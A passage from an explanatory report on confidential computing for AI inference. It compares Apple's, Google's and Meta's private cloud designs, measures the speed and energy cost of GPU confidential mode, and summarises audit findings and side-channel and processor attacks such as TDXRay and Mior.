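On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that its newest models draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini, and that the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tool use by agents, runs on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. Apple also continues to use its own servers.

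*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) gives Google's account of the hardware. Intel TDX isolates the virtual machines, and NVIDIA's confidential mode protects the data on Blackwell GPUs. Google's Titan security chip helps verify the software that starts each machine. Apple and Google also built an open-source version of the host software so outsiders can inspect it.

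That last step is unusual, since the trusted computing base normally excludes the host software. Apple includes it because someone who controls the host might still learn secrets through side channels, so the host software must meet the same transparency and access rules as everything else. Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential VM that receives no outside input, so a bug in the program that reads users' requests shouldn't expose the keys.

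Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware that the service uses. An attacker could tamper with a genuine Intel or NVIDIA chip, and its certificates would still look valid. If the attacker put such a chip in an unlisted machine, the machine's absence from the ledger would expose it. The ledger is less useful if the attacker tampered with the machine before Apple listed it.

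For any component that could leak user data, attestation must also rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware or key at the start of a chain of certificates. According to InfoQ (2026), compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would therefore not break the chain. Google also operates the data centre, so the arrangement depends heavily on the vendor paired with it.

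Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented a four-level scale for private AI services later that month (Converge Digest, *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers*, 2026).

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Privacy policies, with little technical enforcement |
| 1 | Sealed, auditable systems with measured start-up and tamper-resistant logs |
| 2 | Verifiable transparency, anonymous authentication and non-targetability |
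| 3 | Defences against advanced side-channel attacks and tampering in the supply chain, with minimal trust in the cloud operator |

By these definitions, Meta's service would probably reach Level 2. Apple designed the scale around features of its own system, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking.

It is unclear whether Apple has met its own standard on Google Cloud. In June, Apple said the protections would be "gradually ramping" up during the summer preview and promised an updated security guide later in the year. It does not appear to have confirmed since then that they are all in place. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an automated tracker, noted changes to the guide's front page in July and August. The July change mainly added descriptions of the existing design principles, and the tracker's entries don't mention Google Cloud.

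In *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critic on the blog flyingpenguin objects that Apple repeated its old promise after moving to hardware it doesn't make. The critic also points out that without reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the source code and get an identical program, nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source is what runs. This is a fair criticism of the source code, but Apple has promised to publish the compiled programs too, and a device can match those against what a server is running. Researchers can then study the software that the servers run, though compiled code is much harder to read.

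### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched its own service in November 2025. In *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) promises that no one but the user can access the data, "not even Google". Google first used the service for Magic Cue, which makes suggestions based on what someone is doing on a Pixel 10 phone, and to summarise recordings in more languages.

The phone's request goes through an outside relay to a front-end server, which runs in a confidential VM on an AMD processor. The request then passes through other protected servers to a Gemini model on Google's TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the TPU machines offer protection "comparable to a typical TEE", but they work differently.

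A typical TEE keeps the host out of protected memory, whereas Google's hardened TPU platform locks down the whole machine. Only attested software can run on it, nobody can log in to run commands, and the checks rely on a Titan chip. Apple takes a similar approach on its own servers. The lockdown, if it works, keeps out hostile host software, but an attacker who finds a bug in the attested software may face no separate hardware barrier to the user's data. Google's brief does not give enough detail to show how much of a barrier remains.

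The phone also verifies less of Google's system than it does of Apple's or Meta's. It checks only the front-end server, which relies on Google's internal attestation service to check the other machines. That service compares each machine with Google's own reference values and issues credentials to those that pass. Users have to trust Google to run this service honestly, including for the TPUs that process their prompts.

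Google publishes fingerprints of its server programs in a public ledger before the programs handle any traffic. At launch, only outside auditors could examine the programs' code, but Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and to make more of the software available. It has announced a TPU meant for confidential inference, which could bring its platform closer to a standard TEE.

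In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a memory that would follow a user from one device to another. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that this was still a plan. It would be a large change because the system discards everything when a session ends, whereas Google would now have to store personal data for months or years without being able to read it.

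| | Meta Private Processing | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor protection | AMD SEV-SNP | Apple's own chips; Intel TDX on Google Cloud | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Accelerator protection | NVIDIA H100 confidential mode | Apple's own chips; NVIDIA Blackwell confidential mode on Google Cloud | Hardened TPU platform |
| Hidden IP address | Yes, but for some features only until a server is chosen | Yes | Yes |
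| What the device checks | The VM and its software, using AMD's keys and Cloudflare's log | The server and its software, using Apple's public log | The front-end server; Google checks the rest |
| What outsiders can inspect | Programs, for eligible researchers; no models or system prompts | Programs and some source code | Program fingerprints; code for auditors only at launch |
| Data kept after the answer | None | None | None, but a lasting memory is planned |

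Apple's design lets outsiders check the most, provided that Apple has kept its promises for Google Cloud. Google's design requires the most trust in a single company.

### OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere

None of these three services covers ordinary use of ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI was considering encryption for temporary chats in August 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). That November, OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) listed "client-side encryption" for ChatGPT messages as part of the company's long-term roadmap. The model would still have to process the messages in readable form, so OpenAI would also need something like a TEE on its servers.

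OpenAI offers some business customers Zero Data Retention, a promise not to keep prompts or answers after processing a request, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed an addition, Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across several requests. The content stays on the customer's systems. OpenAI was also developing an option to keep it on OpenAI's systems, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. It planned to begin rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. The announcement doesn't describe any attestation that would let customers check the promise, but an OpenAI engineer has argued for combining attestation with safety checks (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*).

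Customers might want such a check because zero-retention agreements state a policy without giving evidence that the software follows it (Kang, 2026, *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*). In November 2026, the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several inference providers, some involving requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, then removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list.

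Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its business service, Model Vault, in September 2026. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can see customers' data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to open-source the software that serves its models, so that auditors can check that the software doesn't log or leak data.

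Microsoft has rented out confidential VMs with H100 GPUs since 2024. Customers can use them to run their own models privately, but they don't make Microsoft's own assistant private. In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published research on confidential inference. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post from late that year, predicted with about 70% confidence that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch private AI clouds by mid-2027.

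### Why providers want to lock themselves out

Private processing lets a company take on work it would otherwise not get. To offer summaries from a large model, WhatsApp had to either break its promise of end-to-end encryption or find a way to process messages without seeing them. Banks and hospitals may be unable to use a service if its staff can read their records.

A court can demand user data that a company can read. In its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times first sought 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, according to OpenAI. It then sought 20 million, which OpenAI picked at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected that most had nothing to do with the case and said it would remove identifying details. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that the court compelled OpenAI to produce the conversations. Another AI company had already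 agreed to hand over 5 million chats in an unrelated case.

Deleting a chat was not enough to protect it either, because a May 2025 court order forced OpenAI to keep deleted and temporary chats, as Axios reported. OpenAI later regained the right to delete them.

A TEE alone would not have kept those conversations out of court, because it protects data during processing and ChatGPT saves users' chats. The company must also either store nothing, as Apple and Meta promise, or encrypt the history with a key it doesn't have. Features such as long-term memory make this harder, because the model must read old conversations.

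A court could also order a company to record future requests. If the company uses a transparency log, it would have to log the altered software, or users' devices would refuse to connect. The company could still comply with the order, but it would find it hard to do so secretly.

### Protecting the model as well as the user

The same hardware can protect a model's parameters, or weights, which are an AI company's most valuable files. The developer encrypts the weights and can withhold the decryption key until a TEE passes attestation.

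This matters because AI companies often run their models on other companies' hardware, as OpenAI does at Abilene and Anthropic at Colossus 1. A TEE could in principle keep the hardware's owner from copying the weights, although there is no public evidence that either site uses one for this. On current NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the protection would also depend on the firewall around the GPU's memory, because the weights are probably stored there unencrypted.

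Developers want to keep their model weights and system prompts secret from everyone, while users want outsiders to inspect whatever handles their data. Meta compromises by logging the fingerprints of its models and system prompts but keeping their contents private. It loads the models in a format that can't contain executable code, so they can't send data anywhere by themselves. However, the models still determine what goes into a web search, and researchers can't read the system prompts that guide them.

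### What a user must still trust

Users have to trust the chip makers. Meta does not try to prevent attacks that involve collusion with its hardware vendors, because a vendor that signed false certificates could defeat the attestation check. Users also have to trust the relay company not to share its records with the provider. Any system that monitors for misuse also requires some trust, because it examines the content and reports something about it.

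The app on the phone is easier to overlook. Meta writes the WhatsApp app that checks Meta's servers, and Apple and Google write the software that checks theirs. If an update made the app send a second, unprotected copy of each message, the server's attestation would still be valid. Security researchers can reverse-engineer the app to look for this, but it would not appear in the servers' transparency logs.

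Most people will never read the server software, so they depend on researchers to do it. Those researchers may have to wait, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a new version, and Meta can delay releasing some security fixes for about as long. Until then, outsiders can see the fingerprint of the software handling people's messages, but not what the software does.

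## What does confidential computing cost in speed and energy?

Confidential mode barely slows a GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that large matrix multiplications on an NVIDIA B300 ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The mode does slow traffic into and out of the GPU, and the effect depends heavily on the software. On a single B200, Asad and Grunseid measured throughput losses from under 1% to 39%.

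Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They ran each test in both confidential and ordinary mode, with the same GPUs, disks and model files. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company that benefits if the overhead looks low, but they also published their unfavourable results.

### The cost of each command

The CPU controls a GPU by sending it commands, such as "run this calculation" or "copy this data". In confidential mode, the commands travel over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that sending a command took 15.7 microseconds (µs) in this mode, up from 3.45 µs. The added delay of about 12 µs is the same for large and small calculations.

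In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters served eight requests at once, and each decode step needed about 185 commands:

extra time = 185 × 12.3 µs ≈ 2.28 ms

step time = 4.51 ms + 2.28 ms = 6.79 ms

Confidential computing cut throughput by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Encryption took only 0.5% of the processor's time, so faster encryption would hardly have helped. Serving more requests at once reduces the slowdown, because each step does more work with the same number of commands. Asad and Grunseid expect the time added to each step to fall from 50% of an ordinary step towards 15% at commercial batch sizes.

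Bundling the commands helps more. A feature called CUDA graphs lets the software record a sequence of commands once and then replay it with a single command. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode lengthened the step from 2.64 to 6.36 ms without a graph, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 ms with one. The increase without a graph is about 20 µs per command, so 12 µs is closer to a minimum than a constant. Serving programs often can't bundle everything. The 185 commands in the earlier example were left over because vLLM, a popular serving program, splits its graph at every attention layer.

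Confidential mode also causes a delay at the end of each step, when the GPU sends the new tokens back to the CPU. Serving software normally prepares the next step during this copy. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. A model with 8 billion parameters lost 34 to 39% of its throughput on an unpatched version of SGLang, another serving program. At 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%.

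A patch moves the copy to a separate thread so the main program can carry on. In Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU test, this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, about the same as in ordinary mode. With the patches, a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% at every load from 1 to 32 requests. The largest loss, 6.5%, came from a test with 4,096-token prompts and 1,024-token answers.

Yin and Wang traced most of the delay to a different kind of traffic, small copies from the CPU to the GPU. They ran vLLM on a B300 with CUDA graphs and 128 simultaneous requests, and still lost 26% of throughput. Each step included six of these copies, and each copy took about 1.36 ms longer. Together they added 8.1 ms, nearly all of the 8.7 ms increase in step time. In another run of the same model, turning off the software's attempt to overlap consecutive steps recovered 57% of the lost throughput.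 Asad and Grunseid's example used a different model and only eight simultaneous requests, so both explanations could be right for their own setups.

### The cost of traffic between GPUs

Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting Blackwell's links reduced the bandwidth of direct copies between GPUs by 11 to 18%. They report a 10% loss for all-reduce, the operation that adds up results across GPUs, but their measured speeds fell from 185 GB/s in ordinary mode to 156 GB/s in confidential mode, which is a 16% loss. Small messages slowed down more, with a short write taking 14.5 µs instead of 3.7 µs.

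With tensor parallelism, the GPUs have to combine partial results in every layer. During prefill, these results cover the whole prompt, and the GPUs spend a lot of time waiting for data. During decode, the results cover only one new token per request, so the GPUs exchange far less data. The delay from prefill is therefore spread over more tokens when the answer is long.

Asad and Grunseid measured the speed loss from confidential computing with MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, on eight GPUs. With 1,024-token prompts, the loss fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. The 1.1% figure was partly luck, since the losses were 2.8% and 3.6% when they repeated that test five times in each of two sessions.

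Splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight reduced the loss to 1.5% and gave 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. An operator with eight GPUs could therefore run two four-GPU copies and, given enough requests, produce almost twice as many tokens as with one eight-GPU copy.

Avoiding tensor parallelism helps most with long prompts. In a 397-billion-parameter model that spread its experts across eight GPUs without splitting its attention layers, the performance loss from confidential computing fell from 11.1% with 4,000-token prompts to 1.9% with 32,000-token prompts. When Asad and Grunseid split MiniMax's attention layers across two GPUs, the loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5% over the same range. These tests used short answers and a less favourable configuration, so the trends are more informative than the percentages themselves.

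The links are slower partly for reasons other than encryption. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured an extra 10 to 15 µs per small exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 µs on Hopper, even though Hopper's links are unencrypted. They attribute the delay to bookkeeping in NVIDIA's firmware. An 80-layer model needs 160 all-reduces per decode step, so on Blackwell the delays could add 1.6 to 2.4 ms to each step. Better software seems to avoid much of this delay, since Asad and Grunseid found no loss when eight GPUs served a single request.

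In confidential mode, Blackwell GPUs also cannot use the usual shortcut of letting network switches add up their results. The switches would need access to unencrypted data, and Blackwell's protection does not cover them, so the GPUs have to do the adding.

### Other tests on Blackwell

In NVIDIA's 14 tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs with patched software, confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, a smaller loss of 2%.

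Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential mode. They found that each token took about 1% longer with software that NVIDIA had adapted. With unadapted vLLM and a large model on eight B300s, the time between tokens rose by 49% under heavy load and by 118% for a single short request.

In speculative decoding, the software predicts several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. This normally speeds up answers, but it adds exchanges between the CPU and GPU. In a test on one Blackwell GPU, it raised the confidential-mode overhead from 21–26% to about 70%.

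Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential computing company Phala, found that the same software lost about 10% of its performance on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. The fixed delays take up a larger share of the total time when the GPU finishes its work sooner. Faster GPUs could therefore increase the percentage loss for unadapted software, even if the delays don't grow.

Confidential computing slows training more than well-configured inference. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight GPUs, training steps took 11 to 13% longer with 16-bit numbers, which they summarise as 10 to 13%, and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers. Verma and Drean lost 18 to 21% of throughput when they trained all of a model's parameters, and 30 to 32% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. LoRA does less arithmetic per step, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of each step.

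Encrypted traffic between GPUs can't explain all of the training overhead in every setup, although Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to that traffic. Verma and Drean reported an 18% loss on Hopper GPUs with unencrypted links.

| Setting on Blackwell | Throughput loss | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| One GPU, unpatched SGLang | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
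| One GPU, vLLM's default settings, heavy load | 13–28% | Yin and Wang |
| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Same model on eight GPUs, long answers | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 397-billion-parameter model, patched software | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit | About 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs | 21–30% | Verma and Drean |

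The low figures are achievable, but an operator who simply switches on confidential mode may get something much worse.

### Why two H100 studies disagree

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured speed losses of 4 to 8% on one H100, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer prompts. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reported gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, but it divided the difference by the speed with confidential computing on instead of the normal speed. As a share of normal speed, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%, still well above the 4 to 8% in the first paper.

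Chrapek and colleagues, from ETH Zurich, rented a server with an AMD processor from Microsoft's cloud and ran Llama 2 7B in batches. Wang and colleagues, from Mozilla's Anonym, used a server with an Intel processor in Google's cloud and ran newer models on a steady stream of requests. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

The age of the software may also explain part of the gap. On an H200, Yin and Wang found that overlapping consecutive steps raised vLLM's throughput by 10% in ordinary mode but not at all in confidential mode. If the 2025 tests used a version without that feature, ordinary mode would have been slower, and the measured slowdown from confidential mode would have been smaller. Wang and colleagues didn't profile the causes of their slowdown, so this is only a guess.

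Their results also show that a modest loss of throughput can cause a long wait. With the larger model, the confidential server reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests and the ordinary server at about 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode but 20.8 seconds in confidential mode, because requests had begun to queue. Wang and colleagues advise operators to start with 15 to 25% spare capacity and then test their own workload.

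Confidential computing slows small jobs the most on Hopper GPUs too. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200 with prompts and answers of only 128 tokens. The time between tokens rose by up to 74%, but the increase shrank to 35% as the batches grew.

### Power and energy

Confidential mode did not raise GPU power draw in Asad and Grunseid's tests. In the worst case, with unpatched SGLang, power fell from 687 to 543 watts because the GPU was idle more often. But throughput fell further, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second:

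ordinary mode: 687 W ÷ 11,137 tokens per second = 0.062 joules per token

confidential mode: 543 W ÷ 6,805 tokens per second = 0.080 joules per token

Each token therefore took 29% more GPU energy. The increase for the whole server would be larger, since the CPUs, memory and fans keep running while the GPU waits. If they drew a constant 500 W per GPU, total energy per token would rise by 44%.

When throughput hardly changes, neither does energy per token. For a 120-billion-parameter model at 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU used 0.276 joules per token in ordinary mode and 0.275 in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential mode doesn't affect energy use. That is true of this test, but in the unpatched test confidential mode left power unchanged while energy per token changed.

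### Start-up and work across several servers

Asad and Grunseid didn't measure attestation, start-up or traffic between servers. Schambach and colleagues found that attesting a confidential VM and its H200 took 1.16 seconds on average. Their verifier ran on the same machine, so the figure excludes network delays, and they skipped part of the signature check because their hardware was a pre-production model. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once at start-up and adds nothing to individual requests.

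Loading a model can take much longer with confidential computing. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model into a B300 GPU in confidential mode with vLLM's default method. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening several encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel. Loading time matters when an operator has to replace a failed server or add capacity quickly.

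Moving a saved KV cache back from the CPU's memory is also slow. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, it raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 ms. Turning off the overlap between steps reduced the wait to 413 ms.

Work across several servers is a bigger problem, because confidential mode stops GPUs from exchanging data directly with the network card. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s between confidential H100 servers, compared with 40 GB/s between ordinary ones. A conversation of 100,000 tokens can produce a 33 GB KV cache, which would take 11 seconds to move instead of 0.8. That delay makes it hard to run prefill and decode on separate servers. None of these teams measured a complete service or a training run across several servers.

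Rubin should avoid some of these delays because it does not need staging buffers. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says performance on Rubin will be comparable to that of unencrypted models, but gives no measurements.

### Price and availability

If a confidential GPU costs the same per hour as an ordinary one, then

increase in cost per token = 1 ÷ (1 − throughput loss) − 1

At the same hourly price, a 3% loss of speed raises the cost of a given amount of work by 3.1%, a 15% loss by 18% and a 39% loss by 64%. Cloud companies may also charge more per hour for confidential machines, but there is little published evidence on this.

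Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of confidential CPUs and GPUs using Google Cloud's prices for spare capacity. For a 7-billion-parameter model handling one request at a time, a confidential H100 GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential CPU. The costs were equal when the model handled 128 requests at once. CPUs are therefore an option for small models with little traffic, but not for the large models behind leading chatbots. Intel supported the study and supplied hardware, so a result that favours CPUs calls for some caution.

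Chrapek and colleagues report that in 2025 only Microsoft and Google rented out confidential H100s for production use, and that no cloud company offered the B100, an early Blackwell chip, in confidential mode. In April that year, NVIDIA made its protection for eight-GPU Hopper servers generally available. Google's confidential H100 machines still had only one GPU each when Wang and colleagues tested them. Apple uses confidential Blackwell GPUs in Google's data centres, so at least one large customer can get newer hardware.

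Customers can also buy a finished service, such as Cohere's Model Vault, which Kerner reports gives each customer a separate deployment. A customer with little traffic can't fill large batches, so confidential mode may add more overhead for that customer than in the best benchmarks.

VentureBeat cites a survey by IDC, a research company, and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting it. The survey covered confidential computing in general, so it is weak evidence about how many organisations run AI models this way.

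## How have these protections failed in audits and attacks?

Confidential computing can fail when a company deploys it carelessly, software on the host exploits leaks or flaws in the processor, or someone attaches a device to the server's memory. Researchers found the failures described here in audits and laboratory tests, not in attacks on real users.

### Deployment errors in WhatsApp's system

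Before launching Private Processing, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. Six consultants reviewed the system in February 2025, with full access to the source code and the protected servers. They assumed the attackers were Meta insiders with physical access to the machines. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of high severity. The reviewers found no sign that Meta could see users' messages during processing or kept them afterwards, but several issues could have let an insider get around the phone's checks.

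Two of these issues came from inputs that the measurement did not cover. The VM read a configuration file after the hardware had fingerprinted the software. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains that an insider could have used this file to load code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have been valid. The hypervisor could also give the VM a false description of its hardware, including an invented device with access to protected memory. Meta now restricts what the file can contain, and the VM checks the hardware description against a fingerprint included in the measurement.

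WhatsApp also accepted the version number that the AMD firmware reported for itself, so an attacker who had taken over old firmware with known security holes could have made it report a newer version. The app now checks the number against a certificate from AMD, which the firmware can't forge.

The attestation reports also lacked a nonce, the random number that shows a report is new. Someone who broke into a TEE once could have copied its report and encryption keys, set up a fake server anywhere and reused the report indefinitely. Each report must now contain a random number from the phone's current connection.

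Meta fully fixed six of the eight high-severity issues and partly fixed the other two. The first partly fixed issue was that attestation proved a server had a genuine AMD processor, but not that the processor was in Meta's data centre. Meta now watches for unexpected changes to its machines and publishes a fingerprint of each processor's certificate in an outside log. The log shows which processors Meta has approved, but outsiders can't confirm that nobody has tampered with them. The second partly fixed issue is that outsiders can't rebuild the VM software from source code and check that they get the same program.

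Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues, partly fixed four and left eight open. Trail of Bits rated three of the open issues as low severity and five as informational.

| Open issue | Rating | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could target users by region | Informational | Timing attacks become harder as more people use the service |
| The app could log sensitive data on the phone | Low | Code review and collecting less data reduce the risk |
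| Logged user attributes could help target people | Informational | No evidence that these logs break the protection against targeting |
| An attacker could store traffic and decrypt it with a future quantum computer | Informational | Work on quantum-resistant encryption is under way |
| An observer can see how long the answer is | Low | An attack would be sophisticated and reveal very little |
| Fingerprints of private files don't cover the file structure | Low | The files contain no code that the VM would run |
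| Splitting text into tokens may leak it through the processor's cache | Informational | Meta will follow the research |
| The transparency log relies on one honest outside company | Informational | An attack would need two companies to cooperate |

A nonce stops an attacker from reusing an old attestation report, but it does not identify the server the phone has reached. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker can redirect a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the phone detecting it, because attestation shows what software a server runs but not where the server is. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. WhatsApp's system is among those affected. To prevent redirection,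 the phone also needs a way to identify legitimate machines.

### The timing leak in Google's relay

Ten consultants from another security company, NCC Group, spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute in 2025. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) lists 11 findings, three of medium risk and the rest lower. The review did not cover the AMD-based platform that runs Google's confidential VMs, and the consultants had to rely on Google's explanations of some internal systems.

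The main privacy finding concerned the relay that hides users' IP addresses. Before a phone sends a request, it contacts a Google server that knows which device it is and gets an anonymous token. The token doesn't identify the user, but if only one phone asks for a token shortly before a request arrives, Google can guess who sent the request. People who regularly send very large documents are also easier to recognise. NCC Group considered this weakness hard to exploit but also hard to detect, and said one insider could in principle exploit it alone.

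Google called the risk theoretical and said the system has so many users that their traffic hides any one person's. That answer is reasonable for an ordinary request at a busy time, but weaker for someone whose requests are unusual. NCC Group understood that Google was working on a further fix.

Overall, NCC Group found strong protection against malicious insiders, but said that Google could still expose user data if it decided to do so "as a whole organization". Google's central authorisation service could approve a modified server that copies prompts, and only the relay would then protect the user's identity.

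NCC Group calls Google's power to approve a modified server unavoidable because Google also builds the TPUs. Any chip maker could add a back door, but approving a modified server is far easier than redesigning a chip. If phones checked every server against a public log, as they do in Apple's design, it would be much harder for Google to approve a modified server secretly.

NCC Group also reviewed WhatsApp's message summaries and reported 21 issues, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. The number of findings is a poor way to compare the two services, because the reviews covered different components and a longer review of a more open system usually produces more findings.

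### Reading prompts from memory accesses

A side channel can reveal a prompt even when nobody makes a deployment error. Before a model reads a prompt, the CPU splits the text into tokens by looking up pieces of it in a large table. The table is in encrypted memory, but the host manages that memory and shares the processor's cache with the VM. By watching page accesses and cache activity, the host can learn which parts of the table the VM uses and in what order. For most models the list of tokens is public, so the order of the lookups reveals the words.

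Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, in *TDXRay*, demonstrated this on Intel TDX and presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. They sent 500 one-sentence questions to a confidential VM, each only once, and tried to recover them from the memory accesses. They measured accuracy as

similarity = 1 − (character edits needed to correct the recovered text ÷ length of the longer text)

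The average was 91.5% for Meta's Llama 3.2 model, with 287 questions recovered perfectly, and 94.2% for Google's Gemma 3, with 316. Another language model cleaned up the raw output. A second test, without this clean-up, used 500 invented personal profiles as prompts. The attack recovered complete credit card details from 79.2% of the profiles with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma.

The attacker needs control of the hypervisor but no physical access. GPU protection doesn't help, because the CPU does the splitting. Most users wouldn't notice the slowdown, since processing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds (ms) with Llama and 346 ms with Gemma.

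The test conditions favoured the attacker. The VM had a single processor core and ran small, 1-billion-parameter models in the open-source program llama.cpp. The researchers also assumed that the attacker already knew the table's location in memory. Finding it took about six hours for Llama, and the location stays valid until the program restarts. Recovery might be less accurate on a commercial server, which handles many prompts at once on many cores, but an operator can study its own servers for as long as it likes.

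The best defence that Hornetz and colleagues tested is a table whose access patterns are indistinguishable whatever the VM looks up. It made lookups 52 to 369 times slower, but they still took only microseconds per token. At 5 microseconds, for example, the lookups for a 10,000-token prompt would take 50 ms, which is short compared with the time the model takes to answer. *OTRO* (2026) explores a similar defence. Chip makers could also let customers lock a VM's memory layout, so the host could no longer block individual pages and wait for the VM to use them.

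In *TDXRay* (2026), a short response to the paper, Intel says developers can prevent the attack in their own software by following Intel's guidelines. AMD, in a document also titled *TDXRay*, describes the techniques as known and outside what SEV-SNP protects against. Both companies thus leave the problem to the developers of inference software. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) say they warned Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2025.

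Trail of Bits had already raised the possibility of such a leak in WhatsApp's system, where it remains an open issue rated "informational". The specific techniques in TDXRay rely on Intel hardware and Meta uses AMD processors, so the results don't carry over directly. But other researchers have demonstrated cache attacks on AMD's technology, and the rating now looks too low for a leak that can reveal whole prompts.

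Fixing the token table would not close every side channel. *SparSEEty* (2026) describes an attack on servers that save work by using only part of a model for each token. The host can infer the tokens from which memory pages the VM uses, when it requests more memory and which parts of a disk it reads. When the auditors examined Meta's and Google's systems, neither padded encrypted answers to hide their length.

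### Flaws in the processors

Host software can also exploit processor flaws, which the chip maker can usually patch. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that gave a malicious host full access to a confidential VM's memory. It needed no physical access and worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware.

In November, researchers at the same university followed it with Mior, which exploits a different flaw. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that Mior interferes with the processor during start-up, so part of the table that records which VM owns each page of memory is never set up, although the processor reports no error. The host can then change the table's protections and read or alter a VM's memory. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. It requires control of the hypervisor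 and the server's start-up firmware, and a plug-in device such as a graphics card, all of which an operator has.

Mior can also forge attestation. The researchers gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one, and the processor signed the false measurement. An operator could therefore use a genuine, approved server to run software that copies prompts, while users' phones received a valid report. A ledger of approved hardware would not reveal this, because the server would be on it.

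In the same week, a team from ETH Zurich and Google made public Skyfall, an attack that reads data a VM leaves in the processor's cache. The team recovered a disk-encryption key, but made this easier by changing the test VM to pause at the right moment.

AMD lists fixes dated 12 August 2026 for both attacks, but it planned to send server makers the complete firmware for Skyfall only in November and for Mior in December. Details of Mior therefore became public weeks before that update was due. Intel's technology needs regular patches too. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities that month, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software. Not all of them had fixes yet.

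Patches protect users only if their devices refuse to connect to unpatched servers. The patch-level error in WhatsApp's system was serious because a dishonest operator has no reason to install a patch if the app accepts a false version number.

### Attaching a device to the memory

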